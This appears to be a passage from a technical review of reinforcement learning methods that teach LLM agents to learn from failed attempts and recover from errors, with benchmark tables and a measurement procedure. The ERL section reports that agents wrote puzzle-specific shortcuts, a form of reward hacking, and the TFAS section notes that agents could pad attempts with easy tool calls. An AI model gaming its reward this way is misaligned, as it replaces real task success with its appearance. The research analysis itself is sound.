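Jiang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, WebShop and MineSweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. GiGPO was their strongest ordinary baseline.

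| Task and method | Success on first attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop, GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The GiGPO agents in this table couldn't see their earlier attempts. With the same kind of memory as LaMer, they succeeded within three attempts 47.9% of the time on Sokoban, 60.4% on MineSweeper and 74.0% on WebShop. LaMer still leads by 8 to 15 percentage points, which is good evidence that an agent can learn to use its failures and that access to them alone isn't enough. The tradeoff is a lower success rate on the first attempt at MineSweeper and WebShop, which matters if users allow only one.

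The results were different with Llama-3.1-8B on Sokoban, where most of LaMer's gain came from better first attempts and little came from learning between attempts. LaMer raised first-attempt success from 5.9% to 17.6%, but two more attempts added less than 3 points.

Short reflections were more useful than full records. Agents that saw only their reflections succeeded on 56.4% of Sokoban tasks, 80.5% of MineSweeper tasks and 92.8% of WebShop tasks. Agents that saw only the records succeeded on 34.8%, 69.5% and 89.3%. But a useful reflection may not be a sound explanation. In a published example from MineSweeper, the agent writes that a square isn't next to any uncovered square, and then that it is next to one showing a 2.

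*RetroAgent* (2026) also reports an advantage for written lessons. Its agent learns from the task reward and from numerical scores and lessons it derives from reviewing its attempts. It solved 78.9% of WebShop tasks, while EvolveR, a system that reuses raw records as examples, solved 17.6%. The systems differ in other ways, and LaMer did well on WebShop even with raw records, so the written lessons probably don't explain the whole gap. Training RetroAgent to write better reflections raised its success rate from 78.9% to 82.3% on WebShop, from 91.7% to 95.6% on ALFWorld and from 32.6% to 38.3% on Sokoban.

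### Searching again without knowing whether the answer was wrong

LaMer's environment reports failures to the agent, but a search agent answering a real question usually gets no such report. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a method called MR-Search to train an agent for this situation. The agent searches and answers, reflects, and then searches again, normally giving three answers. During training, a program scores every answer against a stored one, but the agent never sees the scores, so it has to judge from the evidence whether to change its answer.

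MR-Search compares each answer's score with the average for answers at the same position in other sequences. It then credits each answer with the sum of its own difference and those of later answers in its sequence. Suppose one sequence of answers is wrong, right and right, while the others average 25%, 50% and 50% correct. The differences are −0.25, +0.5 and +0.5, so the first answer gets +0.75 even though it is wrong. Without credit from later answers, it would get −0.25.

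The baseline was Search-R1, which learns from a single final answer. Across seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.7% accuracy with Search-R1 and 41.4% with MR-Search. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.1% to 46.0%. However, the paper elsewhere gives Search-R1 an average of 43.5% with the larger model, which would cut the gain from 3.9 points to 2.5. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, the smaller model improved by only 0.4 points.

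MR-Search also searches more than Search-R1, but that alone doesn't explain its lead, because Search-R1 gained little when Xiao and colleagues let it reflect and search again. Removing the credit from later answers reduced the larger model's average from 46.0% to 43.8%, so most of the benefit seems to depend on linking the attempts in training.

MR-Search raised accuracy from 36.9% to 41.3% on ASearcher, a set of questions that require longer searches. A variant that gave early attempts credit only for later answers reached 43.2%. It did worse than standard MR-Search on all seven other sets, so it is worth trying mainly when questions usually need more than one search.

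### Using retries to improve the first attempt

Retries can also help train an agent that will get only one attempt in use. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Taiwei Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), or ERL, the agent first attempts a task. If it falls short, it reads the environment's messages, writes a reflection and tries again from the start with the reflection in its input. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt. ERL then trains the model to reproduce successful second attempts given only the original task. Unlike in LaMer, the first attempt gets no credit when the retry succeeds.

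The tasks were Frozen Lake, Sokoban with one box, and HotpotQA, in which the agent answers questions by combining information from several documents. For the two games, the researchers withheld the rules and replaced the usual symbols with letters, so the agent had to discover what its actions did. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version without reflection, the agent still gets a second attempt and sees the record of the first.

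| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Qwen's gain on Sokoban was unusually large. GRPO had almost no successes to train on in that task, and a second attempt without reflection was enough to reach 0.59. Olmo gained only 0.03 on HotpotQA, where partly correct answers already earn some reward and the agent has few hidden rules to discover.

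ERL also keeps reflections that led to success and shows them to the agent on later tasks. This memory helped Qwen on Frozen Lake but slightly hurt Olmo on Sokoban, perhaps because it preserved misleading early lessons. In early experiments, Taiwei Shi and colleagues had the agent reflect on successful attempts too. The agent sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current puzzle but didn't help on others, a form of reward hacking. Limiting reflection to failures made training more stable.

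Restarting from the beginning repeats any good steps that came before the error. *R3L* (Weijie Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent identify the step where it went wrong, then restores the environment to that point. If the booking agent swapped the day and month at step 4, the software restores the page as it was before step 4. The agent then continues with its own written advice to check the date format. The training data join the first three steps to the new continuation and leave out the advice. Only the steps from the fourth onwards receive credit or blame, since both attempts share the first three. R3L also multiplies most positive advantages by 3, so that failures don't outweigh rare successes.

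Each cell shows the average reward with GRPO first and with R3L second. ScienceWorld is a text environment for simulated science experiments.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.720 → 0.928 | 0.614 → 0.663 | 0.366 → 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.933 → 0.948 | 0.709 → 0.757 | 0.378 → 0.403 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.912 → 0.962 | 0.695 → 0.746 | 0.368 → 0.398 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.521 → 0.495 | 0.520 → 0.569 | 0.076 → 0.123 |

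Most of the gains are small, and Llama did worse on ALFWorld, where only 12.8% of its retries improved on the original attempt, compared with 73.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. R3L also scored lower than another method on school arithmetic with the smallest model, 0.721 to 0.798.

It is unclear how much the retries contributed even to the largest gain. The paper gives two scores, 0.807 and 0.894, for the smallest model on ALFWorld with amplified successes but no reflection or retrying. The full method scores 0.928, so the retries could have added anywhere from 0.03 to 0.12.

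The method also depends on finding the step where the error occurred. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B located errors on ALFWorld to within one step in 76% of cases. Its retries succeeded 85% of the time when the location was right and 43% when it was wrong. Some of this difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easy to fix. With a total of eight attempts per task, one retry for each original attempt scored higher (0.928) than four successive retries of a single attempt (0.896).

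In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) also have the agent retry from the point of the error, but they reward the correct steps before it instead of leaving them out of the update.

ERL and R3L mainly teach an agent to avoid errors. In the booking example, the successful record that R3L adds to the training data shows only the right date, not the agent's earlier mistake. An agent trained on this record should swap the date less often, but it gets no practice in noticing and correcting a wrong date. A higher success rate from these methods is therefore not evidence that the agent recovers better from its errors.

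### Lessons for tasks the agent has not tried

A reflection on one task may be useless on the next. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model to write more general advice. One model, the actor, attempts each of three or five tasks once. Another model, the reflector, reads the records of these attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions for a batch of new tasks. Only the reflector is trained, and its reward is the actor's success when replaying the old batch with the new instructions.

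The researchers tested the reflector on kinds of ALFWorld task it had not been trained on. With batches of three, the actor completed 49.2% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 42.4% using an untrained reflector and 13.3% using the original instructions. On tasks with two objects, the figures were 42.5%, 34.6% and 27.7%, in the same order. The researchers used these same tasks to pick the best instructions from each run, which inflates both reflectors' scores relative to those for the original instructions.

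Training didn't always help. On the hardest task in MiniHack, a set of small grid games, success with batches of three fell from 18.8% with the untrained reflector to 14.1% with the trained one. A reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of three did worse than the untrained one on all six kinds of ALFWorld task, while one trained with batches of five did better on four. A batch of three hard tasks may contain no successes, which leaves the reflector with little to learn from.

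*CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) combines learned reflection with a bank of past cases. The agent looks up related successes and failures, then writes hypotheses about how the next attempt is likely to go wrong.

### Restarts and irreversible actions

None of these methods relies on advice from a stronger model, but they differ in the other information and restarts they need.

| Method | Signals beyond the final score | Extra attempts | Restarts |
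|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | A score for the first answer | A second answer to each question | No environment to restart |
| LaMer | The agent's own reflections | Up to two retries, in training and in use | To the same starting state, in training and in use |
| MR-Search | Reflections, and a score for every answer in training | Normally two more searches, in training and in use | A new search, with nothing to undo |
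| ERL | Reflections and messages from the environment | One retry after a failure, in training only | To the starting state, in training only |
| R3L | As for ERL, plus hints based on the correct answer in mathematics | One partial retry after a failure, in training only | To any chosen step, in training only |
| Trained reflector | Records of the actor's attempts | 24 or 40 replayed attempts per training example | To the starting states, in training only |

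Retries don't necessarily increase the total number of training attempts. LaMer used 8 sequences of three attempts where GiGPO used 24 separate attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts in a sequence must run one after another. R3L gave half its budget to retries, but its updates took about as long as GRPO's on ALFWorld with the smallest model because the retries were shorter.

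The need to restart a task is a more serious obstacle for an agent that spends money, sends messages or deletes files. Software can reopen a booking page, but it can't unsend an email. In Sokoban, too, a box pushed into a corner stays there for the rest of the game, and LaMer's agent can try again only because the researchers reset the puzzle.

Training with restarts can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, learns how the site works from the mistake, and succeeds on the next attempt. If the restart erases the purchase, LaMer gives the first attempt a return of 0.6, the same as for a failure that cost nothing. Deducting 0.5 for the wasted ticket lowers the return to 0.1. The deduction should apply in full to the attempt that caused the loss, and the next attempt should start with the money already spent.

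Agents trained with ERL or R3L don't need retries in use, so a designer can train an agent in a simulator and then allow it a single real attempt. But the restarts in training also remove the situations that follow a mistake. An agent that always returns to the moment before a bad purchase never practises asking for a refund or finding a connection from the wrong city. For tasks with lasting consequences, some training attempts should continue from the state the mistake caused. The agent can explore on a test copy or through actions that only read information, with human approval for any real action it can't undo.

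## Measuring whether the agent has learned to recover

An agent may succeed more often after training because it recovers better from mistakes or because it makes fewer of them. ERL and R3L mainly teach agents to make fewer mistakes. To tell the difference, a designer has to measure what happens after an error.

### Fewer errors or better repairs

If e is the share of attempts that contain an error, the overall success rate is

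(1 − e) × success without an error + e × success after an error.

The booking agent in the earlier example enters the wrong date in half its attempts. Training could raise its success rate to 29% in two different ways.

| | Attempts with an error | Success without an error | Success after an error | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Training reduces errors | 10% | 30% | 20% | 29% |
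| Training improves repairs | 50% | 30% | 28% | 29% |

Both agents are improvements, but the one that only makes fewer errors is no better prepared for those it still makes. Three measures help to separate the two cases:

- The error rate is the share of steps, or of attempts, that contain an error.
- The recovery rate per error is the share of errors that the agent later puts right in the same attempt, whether or not it completes the task.
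- Success from a given error state is how often a model reaches the goal when it starts from a saved situation in which an error has just occurred.

Two papers define recovery differently, so their figures can't be compared. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts recovery from each error separately, so an agent that corrects the date and then fails at the payment page has still recovered once. By this definition, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines "recovery rate" as the chance of eventual success after at least one failed tool call. On BFCL, a benchmark in which agents meet requests by calling software functions, this rate was about 20% for the small model Qwen3-8B and above 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.

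The recovery rate per error can also be misleading when comparing two models that make different errors. Suppose an agent makes 60 typing errors and misunderstands the request 40 times, and it repairs 70% of the typing errors and 10% of the misunderstandings. Its recovery rate is 46%. If training then prevents 50 of the typing errors and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 22%, although the agent repairs each kind of error as well as before. Starting both models from the same error states avoids this problem.

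### Starting both models from the same error

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, made this comparison for models before and after GRPO training. Their detailed tests used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on two tasks in which a program can score individual actions. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent has up to 10 turns to submit a program, see the unit test results and revise it. In their version of Frozen Lake, the agent has up to 70 turns to cross a grid and never slips at random.

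The researchers first collected ordinary situations from the middle of attempts, half from each model. In each situation, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared the models' average scores. They scored a program by the share of unit tests it passed, and a move on Frozen Lake by the best result the agent could still achieve afterwards.

They then repeated the comparison after inserting an error. On Frozen Lake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the agent's program so that it passed fewer tests.

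| | DeepCoder-MT | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Error states where the trained model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Starting model's success from the error states | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success from the error states | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's choices were on average about as good as the starting model's or slightly worse. After an error, the trained model's choices were usually better. Both models faced the same errors, so a lower error rate can't explain this result.

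The success rates measure recovery less specifically, because the trained model also completes more tasks from the beginning. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often each model succeeds from ordinary situations partway through a task, so it is unclear how much of the 15.6-point gap on DeepCoder-MT, or the 12.7-point gap on Frozen Lake, comes from handling errors.

The researchers acknowledge that their inserted errors are only proxies for real ones. A test on BFCL used errors the models had made themselves. Each model took one further action from each of 191 records containing a tool-call error, 100 from the starting model and 91 from the trained one. The trained model corrected the call in 79 cases (41.4%) and the starting model in 52 (27.2%). Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 24 percentage points for the difference. This supports the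 results with inserted errors, but the test measured only immediate corrections, not whether the agent went on to complete the task.

The trained model's choices were no better than the starting model's early in an attempt, and sometimes worse, but they were better later. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as greater resilience over long tasks. Later situations may also contain more uncorrected mistakes, in which case the pattern could be the same recovery effect. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

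A model may learn to complete more tasks without choosing better actions in general. On a set of command-line tasks, researchers calculated how probable the trained model's behaviour was under the starting model. The trained model's individual actions were only somewhat less probable than the starting model's own, but its whole successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model than under the starting model, because small differences in each action's probability multiply over a long attempt. Training may therefore work largely by making the agent combine familiar actions more reliably, including the actions that make up a repair.

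### The effect of the turn budget

An agent that relies on repairing its plans needs enough turns to do so. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that shows this, Pass@(K, T), which is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T turns. They found that the advantage of reinforcement learning over the starting model on tool-use tasks widened as K increased. Earlier studies of mathematics problems answered in a single turn had found that the starting model eventually caught up.

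Zhu and colleagues also found that trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts, K, rose to as many as 128. They then fixed K at 8 and reduced the turn budget. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, including those for BudgetMix, a modified form of training. InterCode-SQL is a set of database tasks.

| Task | Turns allowed | Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
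| Frozen Lake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| InterCode-SQL | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Ordinary GRPO improved on the starting model by 4 to 13 percentage points with the full turn budget. With a quarter of the turns, the advantage disappeared or reversed. The reversal was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model on DeepCoder-MT, where training lowered success from 42.8% to 31.5%. Some Frozen Lake and BFCL tasks are impossible with so few turns, but that doesn't explain the results on the programming and database tasks, where the agent could in principle submit a correct answer on its first turn.

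While the 4-billion-parameter model trained on DeepCoder-MT, its average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, but the average score of its individual actions in a fixed set of situations fell by 0.097. One likely cause is the pattern in the booking example, where training stopped discouraging an error once the agent could reliably repair it. Another possible reason is that the agent may submit an incomplete program to find out which tests fail. A score based on that program alone would make a useful experiment look like a mistake.

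An agent that is good at repairing its mistakes is better suited to jobs where mistakes can be undone. It can easily submit a second version of a program, but if it buys a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, it can't get the money back.

BudgetMix changes one part of training, the turn budget. For each task, it picks a budget at random from 10% to 100% of the full allowance, in steps of 10%, and tells the agent what it is. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. All attempts compared with one another have the same budget. Under small budgets, the agent earns the reward only if it chooses well early, while larger budgets leave room to repair mistakes.

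Across the four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat training with a fixed budget by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the turns, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full budget it did about as well or slightly better. It also prevented the fall in the quality of single actions.

Part of this gain may come from familiarity. Agents trained with a fixed budget also read their turn limit in the prompt, but in training they saw only the full limit. They might do better with a small limit if they had learned to take the number into account. The study doesn't test this separately.

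On Frozen Lake, agents trained with GiGPO or PPO, which assign credit better than GRPO, kept their advantage over GRPO agents when they had few turns. On BFCL and the programming and database tasks, they did little better than the GRPO agents, probably because useful information about individual steps was harder to extract.

### Practising from the state an error leaves

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), published a month earlier, gives less reason to expect final-goal reward to improve recovery. Li and Cai first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered before any further training. They tested it on BFCL and on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers while following company rules. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each trajectory, marked every step with a clear error and decided whether a later step had corrected it.

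The judge was instructed to count an action as an error only if it was clearly wrong given what the agent knew at the time, so reasonable exploration and tool failures did not count. It was to count a correction only if the trajectory showed that the error or its effects were gone.

| | BFCL | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with an error | 79.38% | 96.04% | 83.68% |
| Steps with an error | 16.27% | 28.74% | 19.49% |
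| Errors later corrected | 19.18% | 17.48% | 18.74% |
| Attempts with errors in which all were corrected | 17.95% | 3.37% | 14.19% |

Li and Cai then trained the model with Reinforce++, an algorithm that, like GRPO, learns from final results without a critic. The trained model made fewer errors, but it corrected about the same share of them as before.

The ReflectPO method gives the agent practice in recovering. It starts with eight ordinary attempts at a task and looks for points where several attempts split and some went on to do worse, and for loops where the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results. A stronger model then reads the relevant part of the record and writes a hint. The software restores the situation as it was just after the questionable actions, adds the hint and lets the agent continue.

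If the booking agent has submitted the wrong date twice and reached a page with no trains, this might mean continuing from that page with a hint to check the date format. R3L would instead restart from before the error.

The credit for every new action after the hint is

(final reward of the continuation − final reward of the original attempt) / σ,

limited to between −1 and +1. Here σ measures how much the estimated value of actions varies across the batch. A continuation that turns a failure into a success therefore earns positive credit, and one that also fails earns none. ReflectPO removes the hint before updating the model, so that the agent learns to make the repair unprompted.

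Qwen3-8B's combined score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 41.3 with Reinforce++ and to 45.4 with ReflectPO. About half of ReflectPO's lead came from dividing credit more finely in the ordinary attempts, and the rest came from the added continuations. Even with deliberate practice, the ReflectPO model left most of its errors uncorrected. The share it corrected was only 2.49 percentage points higher than the Reinforce++ model's, and its share of attempts with every error corrected was 2.70 points higher. It also made fewer errors, which may account for much of its higher score.

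### Failed actions in the agent's history

An error can make success less likely even if it changes nothing in the environment, because the failed action and its error message remain in the text that the model reads before each later choice. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld. They paused attempts a quarter or halfway through and added one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the state of the household or the number of actions left. For comparison, they added the same number of harmless turns with the same amount of text.

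The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original record.

| Turns added | Failures, added at 25% | Neutral text, added at 25% | Failures, added at 50% | Neutral text, added at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Longer histories reduced success whatever they contained, and failures in the history reduced it by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. Three repetitions of the test at the 25% point gave similar results. Removing two real failures from the history raised success by 14 to 20 points. This result is harder to interpret because removing the failures also shortened the history, and the comparison used only attempts with at least two failures.

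Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ALFWorld attempts without a failed action and in only 8.2% of those with one. Most of that gap probably reflects harder tasks, which cause both failed actions and failed attempts, so a failed action itself lowers the success rate by much less than the raw difference.

Wang and colleagues also compared models before and after training that rewarded only the final result. In the ReTool set-up, models solve competition mathematics problems with code, and in OpenThinkImg, they answer questions about charts with visual tools.

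| Task and model size | Attempts with an error, before → after | Success after an error, before → after | Overall success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4 billion | 40.3% → 41.4% | 23.7% → 22.7% | 47.9% → 50.4% |
| ReTool, 8 billion | 30.0% → 38.4% | 49.3% → 26.2% | 51.3% → 55.1% |
| OpenThinkImg, 4 billion | 7.8% → 7.1% | 15.5% → 19.4% | 42.4% → 44.3% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8 billion | 1.4% → 12.6% | 16.2% → 18.4% | 48.8% → 49.2% |
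| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 83.6% → 84.2% | 10.3% → 12.3% | 17.9% → 17.8% |
| ALFWorld, 8 billion | 27.0% → 18.3% | 8.2% → 21.0% | 31.4% → 31.2% |

The two largest changes are a rise on ALFWorld and a fall on ReTool. The rise is better supported, because the researchers trained that model three times and its success rate after an error averaged 21.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3 points either side. They don't report repeated training for ReTool, and they tested it on AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems. All the training was short, at 40 updates for ReTool, 23 for ALFWorld and 8 for OpenThinkImg.

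Overall success for the larger ALFWorld model hardly moved, which hides several changes. The published percentages imply these approximate counts per 1,000 attempts:

| Training | Attempts with an error | Successes among them | Attempts without an error | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 22 | 730 | 292 |
| Final reward only | 183 | 38 | 817 | 274 |
| TFAS | 158 | 83 | 842 | 329 |

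When trained on the final reward alone, the agent made fewer errors and succeeded more often after making one, but it succeeded less often in attempts without errors. The study counts only malformed or rejected actions as errors, so an agent that keeps searching the wrong cupboard makes no errors by this measure. Training may therefore have replaced some invalid actions with valid but useless ones, though the study doesn't test this.

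TFAS, short for Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping, is the researchers' remedy. It measures the share of an agent's tool calls that the software could execute, and compares this share among attempts at the same task. The advantage of an attempt becomes

(1 − λ) × advantage for the final result + λ × advantage for valid calls,

with λ set to 0.17 on ALFWorld and 0.5 elsewhere. If two booking attempts both fail, but one had 9 valid calls out of 10 and the other 5 out of 10, TFAS favours the cleaner one. The agent can therefore learn something even when all its attempts fail. However, the reward for valid calls could also tempt an agent to pad its attempts with easy calls or avoid a risky call that might reveal a way forward.

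TFAS had the highest overall success in all six settings, 3.3 to 10.0 points above training on the final result alone. Simply adding the share of valid calls to the final reward helped less. TFAS was designed to prevent errors, but success after an error also rose in five of the six settings. The exception was the smaller model on OpenThinkImg, where success after an error fell from 19.4% to 10.7% while overall success rose by 5 points, so the agent did better there by avoiding errors.

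The last row for ALFWorld also shows why success after an error is an unreliable measure of recovery. With TFAS, the agent succeeded in 52% of attempts with an error but only 39% of those without one. Invalid actions surely don't help, so the two groups of attempts must differ in other ways, such as task difficulty.

### Why the results conflict

Final-goal reward improved recovery in one study, left it almost unchanged in another and had mixed effects in the third. Part of the reason may be that Zhu and colleagues gave the starting model and the trained model the same errors, while the other researchers let each model make its own. If training mostly prevents errors that are easy to repair, the remaining errors are harder, and the average can fail to show a real improvement in recovery. Li and Cai could test this by running both of their models from the same errors, but they don't report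 doing so.

Inserted errors may also be easier to repair than natural ones. After an agent makes its own mistake, it often still has the misunderstanding that caused it, whereas an altered program may contain a fault the agent would never have written and can easily see. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 models the same inserted errors, presented either as the user's or as the model's own. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that use tools.

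These findings may not apply to the agents discussed here. When Tsui presented models' real, uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no difference between errors inserted as their own and errors presented as the user's. The trained model also did better on the natural tool-call errors in the BFCL test, so the difference between inserted and natural errors can't be the whole explanation.

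How visible the errors are could matter more. A call with an invalid argument produces an error message, while a valid call to the wrong tool may produce no warning. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of tool-calling errors, found that models corrected errors more successfully when the errors triggered such messages. Li and Cai counted many errors that trigger no message, such as ignoring a customer's requirement or acting without checking someone's identity. Training might improve an agent's response to error messages without helping it notice other errors. Nobody has tested this by measuring both kinds of error in the same trained agents.

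The scoring also differed. Programs scored the actions on Frozen Lake and DeepCoder-MT, but a language model judged recovery in the ReflectPO study. Li and Cai don't report checking its labels against human labels. Random mistakes by the judge would usually shrink a real improvement but not erase it, so they are unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

The agents may have learned different amounts. In the ReflectPO study, Reinforce++ raised the combined score by only 1.7 points, and the agent trained in generated tool environments instead of on tasks from the two benchmarks. The Frozen Lake and DeepCoder-MT agents were tested on the same kind of task they had trained on. In Wang and colleagues' study, overall success also stayed almost unchanged in several settings after short training runs. If an agent has barely improved at its task, its results are weak evidence about whether getting better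 at the task also improves recovery.

The evidence so far suggests that training on the final result can make an agent better at continuing from a given error, at least on tasks like those it trained on. This training doesn't appear to reliably raise the share of its own errors that the agent repairs in ordinary use.

### A measurement procedure

To find out what a particular agent has learned, a designer can combine the strengths of these studies.

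1. Define an error before looking at the results, and count errors that produce a message separately from those that don't. Turn off automatic retries in the surrounding software. Failures of the tools themselves need a separate test, because they aren't the agent's mistakes.

2. Run the starting model and the trained model on the same unseen tasks, with the same prompt and turn budget. Record the error rate per step, the recovery rate per error, and success with and without an error. Report counts as well as percentages, since a rate based on a dozen errors means little.

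3. Save the environment and the full history just after a sample of these errors, taking half from each model. Restart both models from every saved state with the same number of turns left. Inserted errors are useful for adding kinds that are too rare in the sample, but their results belong in a separate column.

4. Restart both models from ordinary situations as well, matched to the error states by task and turns remaining. Suppose the trained model succeeds from 45% of error states and the starting model from 30%, while from ordinary situations they succeed 60% and 50% of the time. The trained model gains 15 points after errors but 10 points anyway, so only 5 points are specific to recovery.

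5. Repeat the test with a quarter and a half of the turns. If the advantage vanishes, the agent depends on having time for repairs, and training with varied budgets is worth trying.

6. Score the results with a program where possible. If a language model has to judge them, hide which agent produced each record and have people check a sample of its labels, including steps that it marked as correct.

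7. Collect enough errors. Detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40% with 80% probability takes about 350 independent error states. Take them from many tasks, since errors on the same task tend to be alike. If the budget allows, train the agent more than once.

If the agent's error rate falls but its success rate from the saved error states stays the same, it has learned to avoid errors. If its success rate from those states rises by more than its success rate from ordinary situations, it has also learned to recover. If it recovers from a larger share of its errors but does no better from the saved states, it probably now makes errors that are easier to fix.

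## Testing the agent under failures and in settings it has not seen

An agent that repairs its own mistakes may still fail when a tool breaks or a website changes. A designer can test for this in five steps, starting with the failures that are easiest to notice and score.

| Test | What the designer changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Announced tool errors | A tool returns an error message | Try again or use another tool |
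| Silent wrong results | A tool returns plausible but wrong or incomplete data | Notice the problem and check another source |
| No way round | No permitted route to the goal works | Stop and report what failed |
| New environments | The tools, rules and subject differ from those in training | Succeed at least as often as before training |
| Long sessions | Many tasks follow one another without a reset | Do as well as on each task alone |

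The designer should run both the starting model and the trained model on each test, with and without the change. A ranking of finished models can show how serious a problem is, but it can't show whether a training method caused the differences between them, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. Most published evidence on tool failures comes from such rankings.

### Announced tool errors

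Random failures are a poor test of judgement. If the booking agent retries a failed payment, it looks robust or foolish depending on whether the fault happens to clear. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this by fixing in advance which responses can work. In some attempts the original tool stays usable, so retrying can succeed. In others the benchmark blocks one tool throughout, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest it blocks every route, and the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

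They also add random faults to 40% of calls to the unblocked tools, with at most five per attempt. Six kinds of fault produce an error message, such as a timeout, and three silently alter the data.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues ran seven finished models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks, using the random faults and the benchmarks' usual tools. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The one rise, on a set of only 50 tasks, could easily be due to chance. The largest fall was for Qwen3-4B, which went from 71.9% to 25.2% on one set of retail tasks. Success rates also fell for stronger models, such as MiniMax-M2.5, which went from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom tasks. The fault rate is deliberately severe. On a separate set of retail tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 21.6% of the time with faults in 40% of calls and 53.2% of the time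 with faults in 5%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. During training, its prompt contained recovery notes listing substitute tools, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often attempts had succeeded despite each kind of error. The table shows success with and without these notes at run time.

| Model | Working tools | Faults, usual tools | Faults, extra substitute tools |
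|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Starting model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained model | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained model with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Without the notes, the trained model kept a gain of 6.3 points with the usual tools and 6.9 with the extra tools. Its success rate hardly changed when the tools worked, so it seems to have learned something specific to failures. But giving the notes to the untrained model helped more. An 8-billion-parameter model kept smaller gains of 4.1 and 2.8 points.

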